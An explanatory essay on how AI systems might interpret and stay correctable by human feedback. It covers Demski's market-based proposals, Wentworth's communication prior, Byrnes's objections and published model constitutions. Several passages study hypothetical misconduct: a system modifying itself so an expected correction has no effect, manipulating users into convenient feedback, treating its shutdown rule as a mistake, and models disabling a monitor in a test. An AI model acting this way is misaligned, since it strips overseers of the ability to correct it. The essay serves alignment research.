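The second assistant stays at least about 91.7% sure that the hotel suits the guest, however often the guest complains, and concludes that the guest is joking. A sincere guest who hates the hotel and a teasing guest who loves it send the same messages, so the assistant relies on its original confidence in the hotel to choose between these explanations. If it assumed that guests were sincere, it would solve this guest's problem, but it would also abandon a hotel that a teasing guest loved.

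Demski tries to get both properties by separating them in time. In the second recursive model, people's feedback has its literal effect in the first round, and only later generations can read it less literally. Demski argues that the final result then depends fully on the literal reading and is also fully the product of a more careful one.

This lets people influence the result, which is weaker than being able to correct it. Suppose people complain about systems that book chain hotels without asking, and the first round removes all of those systems. The surviving systems could choose successors that interpret the complaint as being about breakfast, and those successors might start booking chain hotels again. People can make this less likely by also marking down systems that fail to penalise the behaviour in others, but later generations interpret that feedback too.

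In practice, people would also add feedback while the systems were improving. Demski warns that this puts robust listening "at serious risk", because a partly improved system could stop listening on important matters where it was sure people were wrong. Restarting from scratch avoids the problem early in training, but nobody knows how far a system can improve before it stops responding properly to new feedback.

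Demski would prefer an engineering solution, such as training the system to seek the result it would have reached if it had started with its current knowledge. Late feedback would then count as much as early feedback. But the system would have to estimate that result itself, and it might estimate badly for the same reason it misread the feedback.

### Feedback as a message

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, suggested starting from the fact that people who give feedback are trying to communicate. Wentworth's "communication prior" assumes that the sender chose a message because of what the receiver would conclude from it. If X is the message and Y is what the sender wants to convey, the receiver calculates

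P(Y | M), where M = "X is the message that maximises P(Y | M)"

M appears in its own definition, so the receiver starts with a simple reading and improves it in rounds. Wentworth illustrates this with Codenames, a game in which one player gives a clue to several words. The clue "blue" could point to "sky" and "sapphire" or to "sky" and "water". But a player who meant "sky" and "water" would probably have said "weather", so "blue" more likely points to "sky" and "sapphire".

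The same reasoning applies to a guest who calls a hotel "weird" and is equally likely to mean "unusual" or "bad". Suppose "weird" can express either meaning and "awful" can express only "bad". A literal reader who sees "weird" gives each meaning a 50% probability. Now suppose guests choose words in proportion to how likely the reader is to understand them. A guest who means "bad" is always understood when they say "awful" and understood half the time when they say "weird", so they say "weird" a third of the time. A guest who means "unusual" can only say "weird". After one round of this reasoning, the reader's probability for "unusual" is 1 / (1 + ⅓), or 75%. Further rounds raise it to 83% and then 88%.

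Jeon and colleagues' robot made a similar inference when it compared an instruction with others the person could have given. In Wentworth's version, the sender also anticipates how the receiver will reason.

People communicate imperfectly, so Wentworth would replace the ideal sender with a rough model of a human. Y would be something like human values, and X would include training data and any explicit models that people supply. X could also include the system's own source code, since its programmers chose that code expecting it to produce a good estimate of their values. The system might then recognise a programming error and do what the programmers had intended.

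Demski agreed that the recursive models lacked any idea of feedback as an attempt to communicate, but objected that Wentworth's approach builds in one theory of communication that the system could never get beyond. For example, a polite guest who never says "awful" will say "weird" whether they mean awful or unusual, so the right probability for "unusual" is 50%. Each round of reasoning moves the reader's estimate further from 50%. Demski would rather work out what it means to learn at every level, then teach such a system about communication as part of a broader education.

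Treating the source code as a message might let the system revise its theory of communication, although Demski thought this would be very difficult. Doing so would also bring back the danger of arbitrary reinterpretation, because a system that can recognise a sign error as a mistake might decide that its shutdown rule was a mistake too. Wentworth largely accepted the criticism and agreed that there was essentially no theory of how an AI could move beyond its first model of communication.

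### Evidence and prediction in a market

Demski later approached the problem through logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones that nobody has proved. *Frames in context*, which calls it Garrabrant induction, describes it as a prediction market where each trader is a model. A share in a proposition pays $1 if the proposition is true, so its price works as a probability.

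Suppose two traders have $50 each and bet on whether a guest will rebook a lighthouse. The first puts the probability at 0.9 and the second at 0.3. In a simplified market, each divides all its money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to its beliefs, so $60 of the $100 goes on "yes" and the price is 0.60. If the guest rebooks, the first trader ends up with $75 and the second with $25. Traders that predict well gain influence over later prices, so if these two bet on the next stay with the same probabilities, the price rises to 0.75.

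A prediction market normally has a judge who decides which bets pay out. In 2025, Demski proposed thinking of the judge as another trader, with unlimited money. When a proposition turns out to be true, this trader offers to buy any number of shares for $1, which moves the price to 1. Ordinary Bayesian evidence then becomes an extreme kind of trading. A trader that supplies softer evidence might aim for a price between 0 and 1, or might have only limited money to spend. Holding a price at 0.9 resembles a Jeffrey update, while pushing the price only as far as limited money allows has an effect more like that of virtual evidence.

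Demski uses the word "judgement" for anything that can serve as evidence, prediction or both. If Alice buys a share for 40 cents, she is predicting that its price will rise. Her purchase is also evidence about whether earlier traders were right to sell for less. Some traders mostly supply evidence, such as the part of a logical inductor that sets a statement's price to 1 once somebody has proved it, or a trader that buys simple statements because they are simple. Others are more like investors and try to predict what the rest of the market will do.

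In these terms, the remark "weird" can affect the assistant's beliefs immediately, and later judgements can still show that the assistant gave it too much weight. Demski thinks AI systems most need to be able to revise their interpretation of feedback where feedback on the final answer is weak. A checker can settle whether a mathematical answer is right, but in philosophy an argument may be as reliable as anyone's verdict on its conclusion, so each should be able to correct the other.

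One reader asked for an explanation without the trading. Demski replied, in *All of abramdemski's Comments + Replies*, that logical induction is meant to treat probabilities as market prices, so the market is part of the idea rather than just a way of presenting it. Another reader objected that philosophical questions have nothing like mathematical proof to anchor the market, so people with different intuitions would reach different conclusions. The objection seems at least as strong for values. If nobody can give a final verdict on what a guest values, the result will depend partly on which traders start with the most money.

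### Complete feedback

In 2024, Demski used the same market to describe a simple form of corrigibility. A system has "complete feedback" if its trainer can insert any trader into the market. With partial feedback, people can comment on only some propositions, and the system has to infer the rest. Reinforcement learning uses partial feedback, because the system receives only rewards and observations.

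According to Demski, partial feedback always leaves some bad hypotheses that people can't rule out. For example, ratings alone can't rule out a hypothesis that models only what makes guests leave high ratings. With complete feedback, the trainer can insert a trader that works out what this hypothesis would buy and sells the same number of shares, so their trades cancel out. Another option is to let the trainer reduce the hypothesis's money directly.

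This is another route to process-level feedback on every part of a system, including the parts that evaluate other parts. Demski considers it necessary for safety in some sense, but far from sufficient. People still have to recognise the bad hypotheses, and a hypothesis that starts with enough influence might manipulate them into strengthening it. No one has yet proved how well such a system would learn, though Demski expected that a modified form of logical induction could provide a proof. When a reader asked for the mathematics of inserting a trader as feedback, Demski agreed that the idea needed a fuller explanation.

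### Deciding which feedback is legitimate

A system with complete feedback can also respond to feedback it expects. If it predicts that its user will soon tell it to stay still, it will stay still immediately. A user who doesn't want this can word the instruction so that it applies only from the moment they give it.

Trusting all expected feedback is dangerous if the system can influence it, because the system could arrange to hear something convenient, as a child choosing a career might ask the parent whose answer is easier to follow. Demski therefore wants the system to accept all the feedback it has already received but trust future feedback only if it is "legitimate". Feedback the system obtained by manipulating people would not be legitimate, and the system would have to learn this distinction from its trainers.

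That creates a conflict that Demski does not resolve. Suppose the assistant expects a correction tomorrow and is 95% sure that it will be corrupt, perhaps because somebody has stolen the guest's phone. Accepting the correction would gain 10 if it is sound and lose 10 if it is corrupt. The assistant therefore expects accepting it to be worth −9, and has a reason to modify itself today so that the correction has no effect. If it acts on this and is wrong about the phone, it will have blocked a sound correction and perhaps the only way to discover its mistake.

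Designers could remove this incentive by making the assistant treat all future feedback as legitimate, but then it would have a reason to manipulate the guest. Demski asks whether any design can avoid both incentives. The problem resembles fully updated deference, except that the assistant is confident about the feedback itself rather than the guest's values.

### Byrnes's objections

The main objections to complete feedback came from Byrnes, in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, pointed out that logical induction is about beliefs, whereas corrigibility is about desires. The ability to make an AI believe that the sky is green would be a strange kind of control. People can find a plan desirable but implausible, or the reverse, and Byrnes thinks there are good reasons for the brain to keep these judgements separate.

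Demski replied that a logical inductor can also represent desires, as uncertain quantities, and that beliefs can function like decisions whenever the world responds to them. For example, someone could ask a very accurate predictor what they will do next, assuming they will soon own a terrible weapon. The predictor would then be helping them plan, even if its designers built it only to answer questions. A system that learns from a rich enough set of hypotheses might also learn to use its predictions as actions, and feedback on the predictions' accuracy couldn't rule this out.

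Byrnes and Demski agreed that accuracy isn't enough in one case, where a machine does whatever it predicts it will do. Whether it predicts that it will stand up or stay seated, the prediction comes true, so the choice between the two has to depend on something besides accuracy. Byrnes would not object to human feedback that only made choices like this, and would describe it as setting the machine's preferences.

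Byrnes was more worried about feedback that works against the system's own learning. If a system is continually trained to reduce some loss, and people make an edit that increases that loss, further training may work around the edit. This could happen in the market. Suppose a guest has said that they don't really like lighthouses, and the assistant represents this with a trader that gives each rebooking a probability of 0.2. The rest of the market gives it 0.8, and each side has $50. If the guest rebooks three times, the feedback trader will have only $1.54 left. If it turns out that an employer chose all three stays, the guest was right, but their feedback now has almost no influence on the market.

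If the designers gave the feedback trader unlimited money, the guest would never lose their influence, but the assistant could never recover from a remark that the guest had mistyped. Choosing how much money the trader should have, and who may replace that money, therefore involves the same conflict between robust listening and arbitrary reinterpretation.

Byrnes also questioned whether the system needs such a rich set of hypotheses. Its model of the world could come from a limited class, with planning done elsewhere in the system, so designers wouldn't have to search that model for hidden agents. That might leave people with fewer bad hypotheses to reject. But it wouldn't settle how the system should interpret a remark, and the limited class might exclude the correct interpretation.

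### Constitutions for language models

AI companies face a practical version of this problem when they publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to resolve unclear passages by choosing the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, considering the text, the explanations in it and Anthropic's broader intentions. Anthropic expects parts of the document to turn out to be wrong, plans to revise it, and wants to know if Claude disagrees with it after reflection.

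This allows a good deal of reinterpretation, but Anthropic sets limits. Claude must keep to a short list of absolute prohibitions, however persuasive the argument against them. It may object to a correction through legitimate channels, but Anthropic asks it not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even if it is confident in its own ethical reasoning. The purpose is to protect against flaws in Claude's values that neither Claude nor Anthropic has noticed.

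OpenAI takes a similar approach in its *Model Spec*. It asks models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and it ranks instructions by who gave them. Developers and users can't override the highest-ranked rules.

Both companies therefore let models interpret most instructions freely while protecting the means of correction. This seems sensible, because a model that misreads a request for a hotel does limited harm if people can still correct it. But the model also has to interpret the protected clauses. A word such as "legitimate" raises the same question in a constitution as in Demski's market. A model with a mistaken idea of legitimate oversight could resist a correction while believing it was following the rules.

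Hudson's programming test gives some indirect evidence that models follow written terms of this kind, since the three language models almost never disabled their monitor when their instructions described a goal under which shutdown was acceptable. Those instructions were explicit, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would treat a vague clause or an amendment that conflicted with its earlier training.
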